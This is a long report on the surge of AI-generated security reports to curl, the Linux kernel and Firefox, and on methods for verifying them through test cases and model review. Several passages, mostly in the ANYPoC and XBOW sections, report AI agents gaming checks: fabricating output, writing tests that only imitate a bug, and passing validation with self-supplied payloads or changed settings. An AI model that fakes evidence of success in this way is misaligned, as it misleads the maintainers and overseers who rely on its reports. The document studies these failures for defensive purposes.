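Precision was about the same in 2026 as in 2024, but the team had to read more than four times as many reports that did not describe a vulnerability. On these rough figures, there were more such reports in 2026 than in 2025, the worst year for slop.

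Many of the other reports were still useful. According to Stenberg, the share that identified an ordinary bug was significantly higher than before. He wrote in his weekly email *Daniel's week April 11, 2026* that seven reports arrived in one week in April and one of them identified a vulnerability. Reports at the time often described ordinary bugs, and several described unclear documentation.

Stenberg kept raising his forecast of how many CVEs curl would publish in 2026. In April he expected close to 50, in May at least 60, and by mid-June more than 70. Nearly all the flaws were minor, and curl published nothing above Medium severity between October 2023 and October 2026.

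### Why accurate reports take more work

The team's work on a false report ends once someone has disproved it, but a true report also requires Stenberg to judge how serious the flaw is, work out which version introduced it, write a fix and an advisory, and agree on the details with the reporter and the rest of the team.

Suppose that rejecting a report takes one hour and dealing with a real defect takes six. A batch of 100 reports would take 200 hours if 20 of them described real defects, and 400 hours if 60 did. If the number of reports also doubled, the total would rise to 800 hours.

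curl's actual times are probably longer. In mid-April, a new report arrived every 20 hours on average, according to *Daniel's week April 18, 2026*, or about eight a week. Stenberg works at least 50 hours a week on curl. If he handled every report alone and did nothing else, he would have about six hours for each. His slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), put the work at "hours to days per issue" and add that better reports take more time. The fix itself is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem.

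Most of the time spent on reports therefore goes into deciding whether a bug is a vulnerability, which can be a close call. One Friday in April, Stenberg confirmed what would have been the seventh vulnerability for the next release, then changed his mind and classed it as a bug. The length of the reports slows these decisions. One from December 2025 was 736 lines long, according to *Daniel's week December 27, 2025*, and several others that week took a long time to disprove.

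Maintainers also find reports hard to put off. Someone who had worked on the Linux kernel's rules for AI-assisted reports commented on Stenberg's post in May that such reports tend to open with frightening consequences, even when the attack depends on four or five unlikely conditions.

Finding flaws, by contrast, has become very cheap. Stenberg's slides cite an example from Contrast Security, which sells application security tools. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, a low estimate by curl's standards, reviewing them would cost $128,000 in labour, about 400 times as much as the scan, not counting any fixes.

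### Duplicates and unlikely combinations

When several people run similar tools on the same code, they often find the same flaw. Each may send a long, well-written report, and a maintainer has to read each one closely enough to recognise a problem the project already knows about. Stenberg regards very detailed duplicates as a sign of AI use, because he doesn't think people writing by hand would produce them.

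Publishing fixes also attracts more reports. According to Stenberg, whenever curl announces new CVEs, many researchers give the flaws and their fixes to AI models and ask them to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes. This can improve the fixes, but it also means many people search the same few parts of the code at the same time.

Duplicate reports can make a model look less accurate than it is. If five people correctly report the same vulnerability to curl, the project publishes only one CVE. Counting only the first report as confirmed would give a precision of 20%, even though all five were correct.

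curl's size causes another difficulty. The command-line tool had 278 options in September 2026, which gives about 38,500 possible pairs and 3.5 million possible sets of three. Many of these make no sense together, and nobody has written down what every one of them should do. A person testing curl would mostly try combinations that people use. A model can keep trying the others, and some of them will do something unexpected.

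The resulting report can be technically correct and still describe something that no user would encounter. Stenberg writes in his slides that AI is great at finding bugs but "still weak at understanding security context". His view is consistent with the growing share of reports that identify a real defect and with the number of ordinary bugs that people report as vulnerabilities.

### A month without reports

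In *Daniel's week June 5, 2026*, Stenberg said he had apologised to curl's mailing list because security reports had kept him from reviewing other people's proposed changes. He also said that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time, and that he was worried about his teammates.

curl then stopped accepting vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026, a break it called the "summer of bliss". It closed its HackerOne form and ignored reports sent by email. People could still report ordinary bugs and propose code changes, and customers with paid support contracts kept their usual service. The project also delayed its next release by two weeks to allow time for any reports that had piled up.

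The pause could have put users at risk, since a report of a serious flaw found in early July might have gone unread for a month. Organisations that assign CVEs must also respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. Stenberg reasoned that, at worst, a body higher up in the CVE Program could assign an emergency identifier, but this never became necessary. He said it was too early to know whether attackers had gained from the pause, but he would be surprised if they had.

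The maintainers felt relieved within days. They worked on features they had neglected, improved the documentation and took time off. Stenberg said the break was possibly curl's best decision in a long while. Several other projects also took breaks.

Stenberg had feared a flood of reports when the form reopened. The first arrived after 30 minutes, but the first week brought only seven, including one Low-severity vulnerability, according to his weekly emails for August. That was about the normal rate in April, so there was no sign that people had saved up a month of findings. The following week was also quiet, though curl banned one person who had apparently believed an AI model's false claims and reported them.

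The pause gave people a rest, but a single company with an automated system could fill the queue again within weeks. *Daniel's week September 5, 2026* reports that the team again had an "extensive queue", most of it from the security company AISLE, and had stopped assessing reports for a few days to finish a release.

### A higher bar, and an appeal against it

curl's next change was to reject more reports of trivial flaws. Stenberg argues that each CVE has a cost that curl itself barely sees. He estimates that curl's library has around thirty billion installations, and every published vulnerability prompts security teams around the world to assess it and install updates. If practically nobody could meet the flaw, that work protects nobody. The team calls such cases "lower than LOW".

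curl's disclosure policy lists many kinds of problem that it does not normally treat as vulnerabilities. They include small memory leaks, faults that appear only when a programmer ignores the documentation, and most crashes that a malicious server can cause. A Low or Medium flaw that affects only releases more than three years old is out of scope, and curl closes the report without action.

People can disagree about this boundary, as they did in the certificate dispute that MITRE settled in June 2026. When curl connects to a secure website, it checks that the site's certificate covers the name in the web address. A wildcard certificate for `*.example.com` covers names such as `www.example.com`. Because of a bug, some versions of curl also accepted it for `.example.com`, which has nothing before the dot.

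An attack would have required several unusual conditions. The web address had to begin with a dot, which the internet's naming system doesn't allow, so someone would probably have had to add the name to a list on the victim's computer. The attacker's server also needed a matching wildcard certificate, and the attack would have worked only if curl was using certain encryption libraries.

The curl project fixed the bug on 8 December 2025 and added tests for it, but decided that an attack was too unlikely to justify a CVE. One could still have been justified, because certificate checks are meant to stop impostors and this one had accepted a name that it should have rejected. The CVE Program's rules also favour assigning an identifier in doubtful cases.

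The reporter appealed in February. MITRE asked curl for its reasons that month, on 28 May and on 15 June, and curl gave almost the same answer each time. On 24 June MITRE agreed with curl, citing the project's argument that the attack required privileged access to the victim's system. Everyone involved accepted that the code was wrong, so a better test of the code could not have settled the dispute. Stenberg does not say whether AI helped to find the flaw.

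The Linux kernel's developers assign CVE identifiers much more freely. In July 2026 the kernel published 432 CVEs in about 31 hours, according to a count by Jan Schaumann in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs* (Nurpmeso, 2026). By late June, curl had published 206 in its whole history. The kernel is a far larger program, and the count doesn't show how many of the flaws AI had found. But because the two projects' policies differ so much, the number of CVEs credited to a tool depends heavily on which project it searches.

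### Handling minor flaws in public

Projects usually keep a vulnerability secret until users can install a fix. Since 26 October 2026, curl has done this only for flaws it rates High or Critical. It asks people to report Low and Medium flaws in its public issue tracker on GitHub. Anyone unsure of a flaw's severity can still report it on HackerOne first.

A maintainer labels each public report for assessment and later marks it as Low, Medium or not a vulnerability. Anyone can challenge that decision. The team merges the fix as soon as it works, but waits until the next release to add the flaw to the CVE database. A flaw can therefore be public for weeks before most security scanners detect it.

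Stenberg expects each report to take the same amount of work, but hopes that more people will share it. Outsiders could help write fixes and advisories and find the version that introduced a flaw. They could also notice related mistakes before a release rather than after. Keeping reports secret under the old process had little benefit for curl, because the team could quickly rate over 90% of submissions below High severity.

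The risk is that attackers can read the reports too. Stenberg concedes that they will have slightly longer to use a flaw against people who haven't updated, and calls this unfortunate but unavoidable. Careful attackers could already learn about minor flaws before a release, because curl merged the fixes into its public code first. That limits the added risk, but attackers now also get a written explanation before the fix exists.

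Somebody could also reveal a serious flaw by mistaking it for a minor one. Stenberg considers this unlikely because reporters almost never understate their findings. A greater concern may be that curl's ratings are for curl in general, so a flaw rated Low because few people use an option could be serious for a company that depends on that option.

### The Linux kernel and other projects

The best first-hand evidence from another project comes from the Linux kernel. Tarreau, who helps handle its security reports, wrote in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026) that the kernel's security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, and then about ten a week over the past year. AI slop accounted for the increase. In early 2026 the list was getting five to ten reports a day. Tarreau said that most were now correct and that the team had brought in more maintainers.

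| | curl | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in early 2026 | about 8 a week | about 35–70 a week |
| Increase over two years | 4–5 times | about 12–35 times |
| Accuracy | 15–16% vulnerabilities, and a larger share of ordinary bugs than before | "Most" correct, with no percentage |
| What the project handles in public | Low and Medium flaws, from October | Bugs found with AI, under rules Torvalds announced in May |

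Tarreau's claim that most reports are correct and curl's figure of 15–16% may describe similar reports. Most reports to the kernel's security team concern ordinary bugs, according to the Linux kernel documentation, and Tarreau appears to count a report as correct if the bug exists. By that standard, more than 15–16% of curl's reports would also count as correct.

Duplicates seem to be a bigger problem for the kernel. Tarreau said duplicates had never happened before and now arrived every day. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, wrote that AI reports had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable", as quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. People were spending their time forwarding reports to the right maintainers or explaining that somebody had fixed the problem weeks earlier.

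Torvalds concluded that there was little point in keeping AI-found bugs secret, since anyone with the same tools could find them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*, under the kernel's rules people should treat AI-found vulnerabilities as public and send them straight to the relevant maintainers, with a reproducer they have verified.

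The kernel's rule therefore depends on how somebody found the flaw, while curl's depends on how serious it is. Under the kernel's rule, the High-severity flaw that Anthropic's scanner found in curl in September would have been public from the start. The curl project kept it private for four weeks, until a fixed version was ready. The kernel's approach makes sense if attackers are likely to have found the flaw already, but usually nobody can confirm that they have.

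There is less evidence from other projects. In April, Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether others had seen the same trend, and people from more than 20 projects, including Python, Django and Firefox, said they had. He called the poll unscientific, and people with too many reports were probably more likely to answer. The replies show that the problem extends well beyond curl, but they include no figures for volume, duplicates or accuracy.

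Stenberg's slides also list 271 vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox in spring 2026, and 127 in Chrome, up from 30. These counts show that developers accepted many findings, but they don't include rejected findings, so nobody can calculate precision from them.

### Who benefits, and who pays?

The argument for accepting all these reports is that ignoring one leaves an existing flaw in place, and attackers can search the same public code with the same models. The duplicates support this argument, because if several strangers can independently find the same flaw in one week, an attacker probably can too. Stenberg himself defends the reports, writing that every problem reported leads to a fix and a better product.

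This argument is strongest for serious flaws. An attacker gains little from a bug that needs a strange combination of options, and most of curl's recent vulnerabilities were minor. But the team can't tell which report contains a serious flaw until someone reads it. If curl had ignored reports in September because most were trivial, it would have missed the High-severity flaw that Anthropic reported that month.

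Maintainers bear much of the burden, while everyone who uses the software benefits. Most curl contributors are volunteers, although Stenberg has worked on curl full time since 2019, funded by companies that buy support. He wants more companies to buy support so that curl can hire more developers. When the project announced that it would pause security support in July for everyone except paying customers, no new customers signed up. Stenberg took this as a sign that companies weren't worried about the pause.

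Funding is also very uneven across open source. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) summarises an article written for a policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists. The article contrasts the Linux Foundation's income of about $292 million in 2024 with the Apache Software Foundation's $2.4 million. Most users of open-source software pay nothing for it, and maintainers will still have to judge each contribution however good AI models become.

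People who report flaws could take on more of the work. Stenberg says that very few of them supply a fix or help to write one, even though AI tools can often draft a patch. He asks for a short explanation written by a person, a way to reproduce the flaw and a proposed fix, and considers even a patch that is 80% complete valuable. Google says that CodeMender, its AI agent for repairing vulnerabilities, contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025. Maintainers still have to review such fixes, but they don't have to write them from scratch.

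The number of reports may eventually fall. Some people expect this because fuzzing found many flaws at first and fewer later. But new features and even bug fixes introduce new flaws, and better models find old ones that earlier models missed. When curl changed its rules in October, Stenberg did not expect the number to fall for at least several months.

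## How much does running a test case improve precision?

Google and the Linux kernel's developers now ask people who report flaws for proof. A tool can apply the same rule to its own findings by building a test case for each suspected flaw and discarding those it can't demonstrate. In the most informative controlled experiment so far, a system that did this raised the share of real reports from 50% to between 83% and 94%, counting ordinary bugs as real, but it failed to produce a valid test for more than a third of the real reports. When general-purpose coding agents wrote tests without an independent check, only 51% of the reports they passed were real.

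### Why memory errors are easier to confirm than other flaws

In verification by execution, a model first reports a suspected flaw, such as a program writing past the end of a block of memory when it opens a malformed image. An agent then builds a test case, here the image, and runs the program on it in a container or virtual machine, where it can't harm anything else. Ordinary software called an oracle checks whether the flaw appeared, so the result doesn't depend on how fluently the model argued.

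Running a test case can clearly confirm a memory error because memory errors are errors in any program. AddressSanitizer, a widely used detector, adds checks when developers build a program. These stop the program with an error message if it accesses memory it shouldn't. No program has a good reason to use memory it has already released, so the same checks work whatever the program is for. In Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that such tools "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations". They had earlier sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 found in Firefox, all of which were real.

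A flaw in access control may produce no error. When a web shop shows one customer another customer's invoice, the server finds the record and sends the page as it would for the owner. Whether this is a flaw depends on who is allowed to see the invoice, and the developers may never have written that rule down. Logic flaws, such as a discount that a customer can apply twice, are similar.

XBOW uses ordinary code to settle some of these questions. Dolan-Gavitt describes planting a long random string somewhere an attacker shouldn't be able to reach, such as a file on the server or a row in a database. If the agent can produce the string, it must have got in. XBOW can plant strings in files and databases automatically, but a person has to decide which pages or profile fields should be private before it can test access rules. With strings planted by hand, an agent found a way around the permission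 checks in Redmine, a project-management system.

This method only works for flaws that expose information. A logic flaw that lets a customer pay too little, for example, doesn't reveal a secret. Dolan-Gavitt lists logic flaws among the types that are inherently difficult to validate automatically, along with flaws that let one user reach another's records by changing an identifier in a request. XBOW also can't plant anything on a server it doesn't control, so for some types of flaw there it relies on rougher signs, which produce somewhat more false alarms.

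XBOW applied its checks to web applications from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software, and attacked each application 100 times for each type of flaw. By August 2025 it had reported 174 vulnerabilities, and 22 CVEs had been issued. Someone still had to find the maintainers and send reports for about 650 more findings. The slides have "zero false positives" in their title, but they don't include the number of candidates the checks rejected or the number of reports maintainers accepted.

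### ANYPoC on true and false reports

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ANYPoC*, tested how well a system can separate true reports from false ones by building tests. ANYPoC takes a written bug report from any source and either returns a working test or rejects the report. It divides the work between three agents:

- An analyzer reads the code and documentation and rejects reports that contain factual errors. One report claimed that copying zero bytes from a null pointer broke the rules of the programming language Rust. The analyzer found that a newer version of the documentation had changed the rule, and it rejected the report.
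- A generator writes a test, runs it and revises it until the bug appears. It then runs the finished test again and saves the logs. It can also give up.
- A checker decides what signal would show the bug, reruns the test in a fresh environment and looks for that signal. It can't see the generator's reasoning, and it also rejects tests that depend on unrealistic conditions.

The agents also build up notes on each project, including how to compile it with a memory-error detector. In a separate trial on 96 true reports, with the analyzer switched off, the notes raised the number of valid tests from 56 to 65.

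ANYPoC's checker is itself a model, and for many bugs it has to judge what counts as evidence. One bug in Firefox's JavaScript engine slowed a calculation but didn't affect its result. The test showed that the affected loop took 165 milliseconds and a similar one took 5. A crash detector would have missed this bug, so a model had to decide that the difference in speed proved it.

The main experiment used 96 true and 96 false bug reports about seven large projects, including Firefox, Chromium and OpenSSL. Half of each group came from the team's own AI bug finder and half from the projects' public bug trackers. Zhao and colleagues ran ANYPoC with two agents, Claude Code (Opus 4.5) and Codex (GPT-5.2-Codex), and ran each agent without ANYPoC for comparison. They then checked every test by hand and counted it as valid only if it triggered the bug in the real program and showed concrete evidence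 of it.

| System | True reports with a valid test | True reports with an invalid test | True reports rejected | False reports rejected | Share of passed reports that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 43 of 96 | 51 | 2 | 4 of 96 | 51% |
| ANYPoC with Claude Code | 62 of 96 | 6 | 28 | 82 of 96 | 83% |
| Codex | 47 of 96 | 40 | 9 | 14 of 96 | 51% |
| ANYPoC with Codex | 61 of 96 | 2 | 33 | 92 of 96 | 94% |

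Without ANYPoC, the agents passed nearly every report, true or false. In the filter formula given earlier, s and f were almost equal, so precision barely changed. All four systems could run code, so access to a command line wasn't enough to tell true reports from false ones.

The comparison may be biased, because Zhao and colleagues drew 48 of the false reports from those ANYPoC had already rejected. The other 48 came from bug trackers, and ANYPoC rejected 40 of them with Claude Code and 47 with Codex. Its advantage therefore doesn't depend on the first 48.

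Precision would be lower in ordinary use because a smaller share of the reports would be real. The team's bug finder had produced 1,214 reports when they assembled the test set, and they identified 48 of those (4%) as true. At that rate, and with the same error rates, about 17% of the reports that passed would be real with Claude Code and 39% with Codex.

Much of the filtering also happened before any test ran. On average, the analyzer made 72% of the correct rejections by reading, the generator made 21% and the checker 7%. The later agents might have caught many of the same reports if the analyzer had let them through, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test this, since they switched the analyzer off only for true reports. Their results show that the whole system works, but not how much of the improvement comes from running the tests.

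With Claude Code as the agent, ANYPoC cost $5.02 per report, about twice the $2.42 for Claude Code alone. Zhao and colleagues also tried running plain Claude Code twice, for a similar price. The two runs produced valid tests for 56 true reports, six fewer than ANYPoC, and left 366 tests for a person to check, compared with 82 for ANYPoC.

The team then used ANYPoC to search for new bugs in 12 projects. Their bug finder produced about 2,700 reports, most wrong or duplicates, and three of the researchers used ANYPoC to help narrow these down to 121 new bugs. Developers had confirmed 108 of the bugs and had not yet decided on the other 13. They had fixed 92 and added 46 of the tests to their own test suites. Developers judged that two further reports described intended behaviour, but clarified their documentation in response.

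Any genuine bug counts as correct in these results, and only two of the 121 had received CVEs. Zhao and colleagues also made their own selection from the reports ANYPoC passed and don't say how many it passed, so its precision in this search is unknown.

### Tests that pass without showing the flaw

An agent that has to produce a test may produce one that only looks successful. When the agents worked alone on true reports, 51 of Claude Code's 94 tests and 40 of Codex's 87 were invalid. Some tests were separate programs that imitated the target's behaviour without running the faulty code. Others called internal functions directly or needed an unrealistic set-up, although ordinary use could have triggered the bug. Sometimes the agent invented the output.

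False reports make this worse, because no valid test can demonstrate a bug that doesn't exist. Zhao and colleagues told the agents to say so if a test was impossible, but Claude Code did this for only 4 of the 96 false reports. They blame "reward hacking", meaning that training has rewarded models for output that looks successful even when it is wrong. That is plausible, but they didn't test it against other explanations.

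An independent checker catches some of these tests by running them again. One report claimed that a program would cut a large number down to fit a smaller space, causing an overflow. The generator supplied a test and logs. The checker worked out that an overflow should trigger a particular error message, ran the test under several settings and never saw the message, so it rejected the test. Even with this check, 14 false reports passed with Claude Code and 4 with Codex.

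Non-AI checks can also pass false findings if they accept the wrong evidence. Dolan-Gavitt gives three examples from XBOW's check for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in the browser of someone visiting a trusted site. The check opened a link supplied by the agent and looked for a message on the screen. One agent submitted a link that contained the code itself, so the message appeared without any flaw in the site. Another took advantage of XBOW having switched off a browser protection by mistake. A third wrote its message to the browser's log, which the check also accepted as proof.

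Each time, the check tested for something that usually accompanies the flaw instead of the flaw itself. Random strings are more robust because an agent can't guess them.

Requiring stricter evidence means missing more real flaws. To confirm that an attacker can read files on a server, XBOW could ask for a request that returns one well-known system file. That would let through more false alarms, such as the one where the agent was reading its own machine's password file. XBOW could instead ask for a script that returns any file the checker names. This is much harder to fake, but an agent that has found a real flaw may not manage to write the script.

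### Proving what an attacker could do

*Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) extends planted secrets to a wider range of attacks. Its system requires two kinds of proof. A proof of vulnerability shows that the program breaks a security rule when tested in isolation. A proof of exploitability must show that an attacker gains a new ability against a running copy of the software, set up for normal use.

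A model tries to produce each proof, and a small non-AI program checks the result. Most of the checks use a fresh random secret:

| What the attacker gains | What the oracle checks |
|---|---|
| Running commands on the server | A prepared script has run and written the secret to a file |
| Reading files | The proof returns a secret stored on the server |
| Writing files | The secret appears in a file that didn't exist before |
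| Making the server contact other machines | A listener receives the secret from the server itself |
| Getting past a login | The proof returns a secret held behind the login |
| Taking the service offline | The program has crashed, stopped responding or failed to finish |

Each oracle tests for an ability, so it can confirm many types of flaw. For example, the oracle for running commands covers nine of the ten types that attackers exploited most in 2025. People review each oracle and software set-up once and can then reuse them, instead of reviewing every finding.

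Antiproof can therefore start with a very large number of candidates. Its detectors, which models write and refine using past vulnerabilities, are designed to miss as few flaws as possible. On two sets of known vulnerabilities, the system detected 64 of 66 (97%) with its best model and at least 59 (89%) with every model tested. Claude Code and Codex on their own averaged between 56% and 59%. But the detectors raised 32,705 candidates on those 66 targets, roughly 500 for every known flaw they found.

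The recall figure may be too high. Shakevsky and colleagues had studied more than 400 past CVEs in the projects they evaluated, which could have made the detectors unusually well suited to that code. They also count a vulnerability as detected if the system reports an equivalent finding, so the figure doesn't show how many real flaws would get through both proofs.

They then scanned 50 widely used open-source projects for new vulnerabilities. The table shows the total and some of the projects whose results differed most.

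| Project | Candidates | Broke a security rule in isolation | Gave an attacker a new ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system | 4,118 | 190 | 65 |
| FreeBSD, an operating system | 3,828 | 180 | 3 |
| QEMU, which emulates computers | 460 | 36 | 0 |
| vLLM, which runs language models | 251 | 56 | 49 |
| Tomcat, a web server | 98 | 34 | 32 |
| All 50 projects | 17,574 | 1,212 | 510 |

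About 7% of the candidates passed the first check and 3% passed both. These percentages don't measure precision, because a candidate without a proof may still be a real vulnerability. The differences between projects could arise because most of FreeBSD's 180 flaws are harmless, or because attacks on an operating system are harder to build and set up than attacks on a web server.

The whole scan cost $2,828, or about $5.50 for each of the 510 proofs. Shakevsky and colleagues chose 100 findings for manual review and disclosure because they lacked time for more, and had so far received 12 CVEs. They don't say how many of the 100 proved to be real vulnerabilities, so Antiproof's precision is unknown, though its oracles require much stronger evidence than a crash.

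### Firefox and its 271 bugs

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has used AI to look for vulnerabilities both with and without test cases. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says its early experiments had models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read high-risk code and report vulnerabilities. The results showed some promise but included too many false positives to continue on a large scale. Mozilla gives no error rate for these attempts.

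In February 2026, Anthropic sent Mozilla a first batch of bugs found by Claude. After fixing them, Mozilla built its own harness on top of its fuzzing system. The harness gives each virtual machine one source file and tells the model that the file contains a bug. The model then has to find the bug and demonstrate it with a test case. Some of the tests are elaborate. To trigger one memory error, the model simulated a malicious version of the servers that translate website names into addresses.

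Mozilla started with Claude Opus 4.6 and later switched to Mythos Preview. It credits Mythos Preview with finding 271 of the security bugs fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It fixed 423 security bugs in total in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said in Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* that there had been "fewer than 15" false positives in total. Counting 14 false positives and only the 271 bugs gives a false discovery rate of about 5%. The real rate is probably a little lower, because the harness also found bugs that Mozilla fixed in other releases.

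Most of the false positives came from tests that changed something an attacker couldn't change, such as by switching on a setting meant for testing. The model may alter Firefox's own source code when it looks for ways out of the sandbox, the restricted process in which Firefox runs a website's code. But it may alter only the part that runs inside the sandbox, because such an attack assumes that the attacker already controls that process. When a test breaks a rule like this, Mozilla updates the harness to prevent similar tests.

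Mozilla hasn't published how many candidates the harness rejected or how many of those were real, so the harness's precision is much better documented than its recall.

The before-and-after comparison also can't isolate the effect of running tests, because the models improved over the same period. Mozilla credits both the better models and the testing, though it describes the ability to create and run test cases as the harness's key feature.

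Mozilla's severity standards also help explain the low error rate. Mozilla rates a bug as high severity when AddressSanitizer reports certain kinds of memory error, and it assumes that an attacker could exploit any of them with enough effort. The harness therefore has to pass nearly the same test that Mozilla uses to recognise a serious bug. A project that asks for more evidence of harm would accept fewer of the same findings.

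Mozilla was still using frontier models to find and fix Firefox bugs in November, but it had changed how it publishes them, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026). In Firefox 150, three CVEs covered 316 bugs that Mozilla had found internally, including those from Mythos Preview. Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug it finds itself. If the harness is measured by CVEs or advisories, the count could therefore rise sharply without any change in the number of bugs.

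### How the AI Cyber Challenge scored accuracy

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge based its scoring on execution. In the August 2025 final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help, according to *SoK*, a study of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026). The organisers had prepared 63 vulnerabilities, most of them planted by hand, in real C and Java projects.

Under the AIxCC (2025) rules for the final, a test earned up to two points if it caused a crash the organisers could reproduce, and nothing otherwise. A working repair earned up to six points because it is more useful to maintainers. Systems could also earn a point for correctly judging whether a static-analysis warning was true. Five of the 13 warnings the organisers sent out were false.

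A system's score for each project was then multiplied by a figure that depended on r, the share of its submissions that were accurate:

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

A system lost almost no points if 90% of its submissions were accurate. It lost 6% of its points at 50% accuracy, 13% at 40% and 66% at 10%. Tests that failed to cause a reproducible crash counted as inaccurate, but duplicates of a working test didn't affect accuracy.

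The penalty is mild for a system that is usually right. Suppose a system has submitted nine working tests, each earning the full two points, and one failed test. Submitting another test would raise its expected score if that test had more than about a 1% chance of working. With five working and five failed tests, the chance would have to be more than about 11%. The formula therefore discourages submitting many bad tests, but not an occasional wild guess.

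The light penalty for failures makes sense in a contest where a computer runs each test and nobody has to read an argument. A maintainer who had to review the failures by hand would want a much heavier penalty. Systems could also discard their own bad candidates without losing points, so the accuracy score does not count those.

### Codex Security's relative figures

OpenAI's Codex Security, which scans a company's code for vulnerabilities, also tests findings in an isolated environment where it can. When OpenAI released it to more customers in March 2026, it reported that false positive rates had fallen by more than 50% across all repositories during the trial period. It also said that findings with exaggerated severity had fallen by more than 90%, and that in one case repeated scans of the same code had cut "noise" by 84%.

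These figures are all relative, and OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. Halving the share of wrong findings would leave 40% wrong if it started at 80%, or 10% if it started at 20%. OpenAI also doesn't define "noise", which could include real but unimportant bugs.

Running tests was only one of the changes that could have produced the improvement. Codex Security also describes what each project trusts and where it is exposed, and learns from users' corrections. OpenAI says testing findings in an environment tailored to the project can reduce false positives further, but doesn't say by how much.

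As further evidence of low noise, OpenAI says that critical issues appeared in fewer than 0.1% of the 1.2 million code changes scanned in a month. That percentage measures how often the tool raises a critical alert, not how often those alerts are correct, so it would be the same even if all 792 critical findings were wrong.

### Real behaviour that doesn't matter

A successful test proves that a program behaves in a certain way, but the behaviour may be harmless or intended. Curl received 45 findings with reproducers from Anthropic's scanner, but 36 of them turned out to be ordinary bugs, and rerunning the tests would not have changed that.

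Most crashes fall far short of a serious attack. Carlini and colleagues regularly run models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and grade the worst crash on a scale of one to five. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at the two lowest levels and a handful at the next two, and it took full control of the program in ten cases. An oracle that only detects crashes would accept all of these results.

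The Firefox bugs found by Opus 4.6 may be another example. Anthropic says that the 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 were over ten times as many as Mozilla found with Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148, which would make the earlier total 27 or fewer. Yet Mozilla had confirmed all 112 bugs that Anthropic sent, so most of them either weren't counted as vulnerabilities or were fixed in other releases.

Antiproof requires proof that an attacker gains a new ability, which removes many harmless bugs. But its oracle for reading files would still accept access that a home storage device allows on purpose. To handle such cases, Antiproof has a model describe what each project promises to protect, though Shakevsky and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions need to be more accurate. They also note that maintainers sometimes dismiss a flaw that attackers are already using, so a maintainer's verdict isn't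 always the safer one.

### Real flaws that the check throws away

ANYPoC provides the clearest measurement of lost recall because Zhao and colleagues tested it on 96 reports they knew to be true. It rejected 28 of them with Claude Code and 33 with Codex. A few more passed with an invalid test, which a maintainer might have dismissed. Counting these, Claude Code left 35% of the true reports without a valid test and Codex left 36%.

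The loss was greater for reports from bug trackers. ANYPoC produced valid tests for 24 and 26 of those 48 reports, compared with 38 and 35 of the 48 from the team's own bug finder. ANYPoC had already filtered the bug finder's reports, so they may include more bugs of the kind it can demonstrate. If so, a loss of about half is the better estimate.

Checking rejected reports by hand is another way to find out whether a filter discards real bugs. Zhao and colleagues checked 48 randomly chosen rejections and confirmed that all were invalid. But with a sample of that size, up to about 6% of rejected reports could still be real bugs. If ANYPoC rejected most of the remaining 1,166 reports, it could have discarded around 70 real bugs, more than the 48 known ones.

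Some flaws are hard to demonstrate because they depend on precise timing, special hardware or a login service run by another company. Others may be too difficult for the model. Opus 4.6 tried several hundred times to turn vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks and succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment. The vulnerabilities were real in both experiments, but a filter that required a working attack would have discarded nearly all of them if it had relied on Opus 4.6.

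A model may refuse to write an attack because of its safety training, which Shakevsky and colleagues list as another source of missed flaws. When deciding how serious a bug is, Mozilla generally accepts the memory error as sufficient evidence instead of building a working attack. This lowers the risk of dismissing a real vulnerability and leaves its engineers more time to find and fix others.

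## How much does a second opinion from a model improve precision?

When running a test can't show whether a finding is real, a second model can still judge it, often for a few cents. In studies from 2025 and 2026, the effect on precision ranged from almost nothing to a large improvement. Models did best when they checked one specific claim at a time and could search the code for evidence. The most effective filters removed over 90% of false alarms, but they usually dismissed some real flaws too, in several cases more than a fifth.

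### Four kinds of second opinion

- **Rereading:** the model checks its own finding in the same session, with its earlier reasoning still in view.
- **Fresh review:** a new session of the same model receives the finding without that reasoning, often with instructions to refute it.
- **Cross-model review:** a different model checks the finding.
- **Alert triage:** a model applies fixed written criteria to alerts from a conventional analyser such as CodeQL.

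Some systems build these checks into longer pipelines, as with OpenAnt's refuting stage and Microsoft's debating agents. But few studies have systematically measured how well models verify a scanner's output, according to *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026).

### A model checking its own findings

Having a model check its own work in a new session seems to help little. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. The same model then looked for the errors, either in the session that had produced the work or in a new one. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 27.1% in the original session and 28.6% in a new one, and the difference was not statistically significant. This evidence is indirect because few of the errors were security flaws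 and the model was searching for errors instead of judging a report.

A model that checks its own answer in a new session no longer sees its earlier reasoning, but it still has the tendencies that led to the mistake. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models check answers to questions about medical images. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, although they were not told which model had written each answer.

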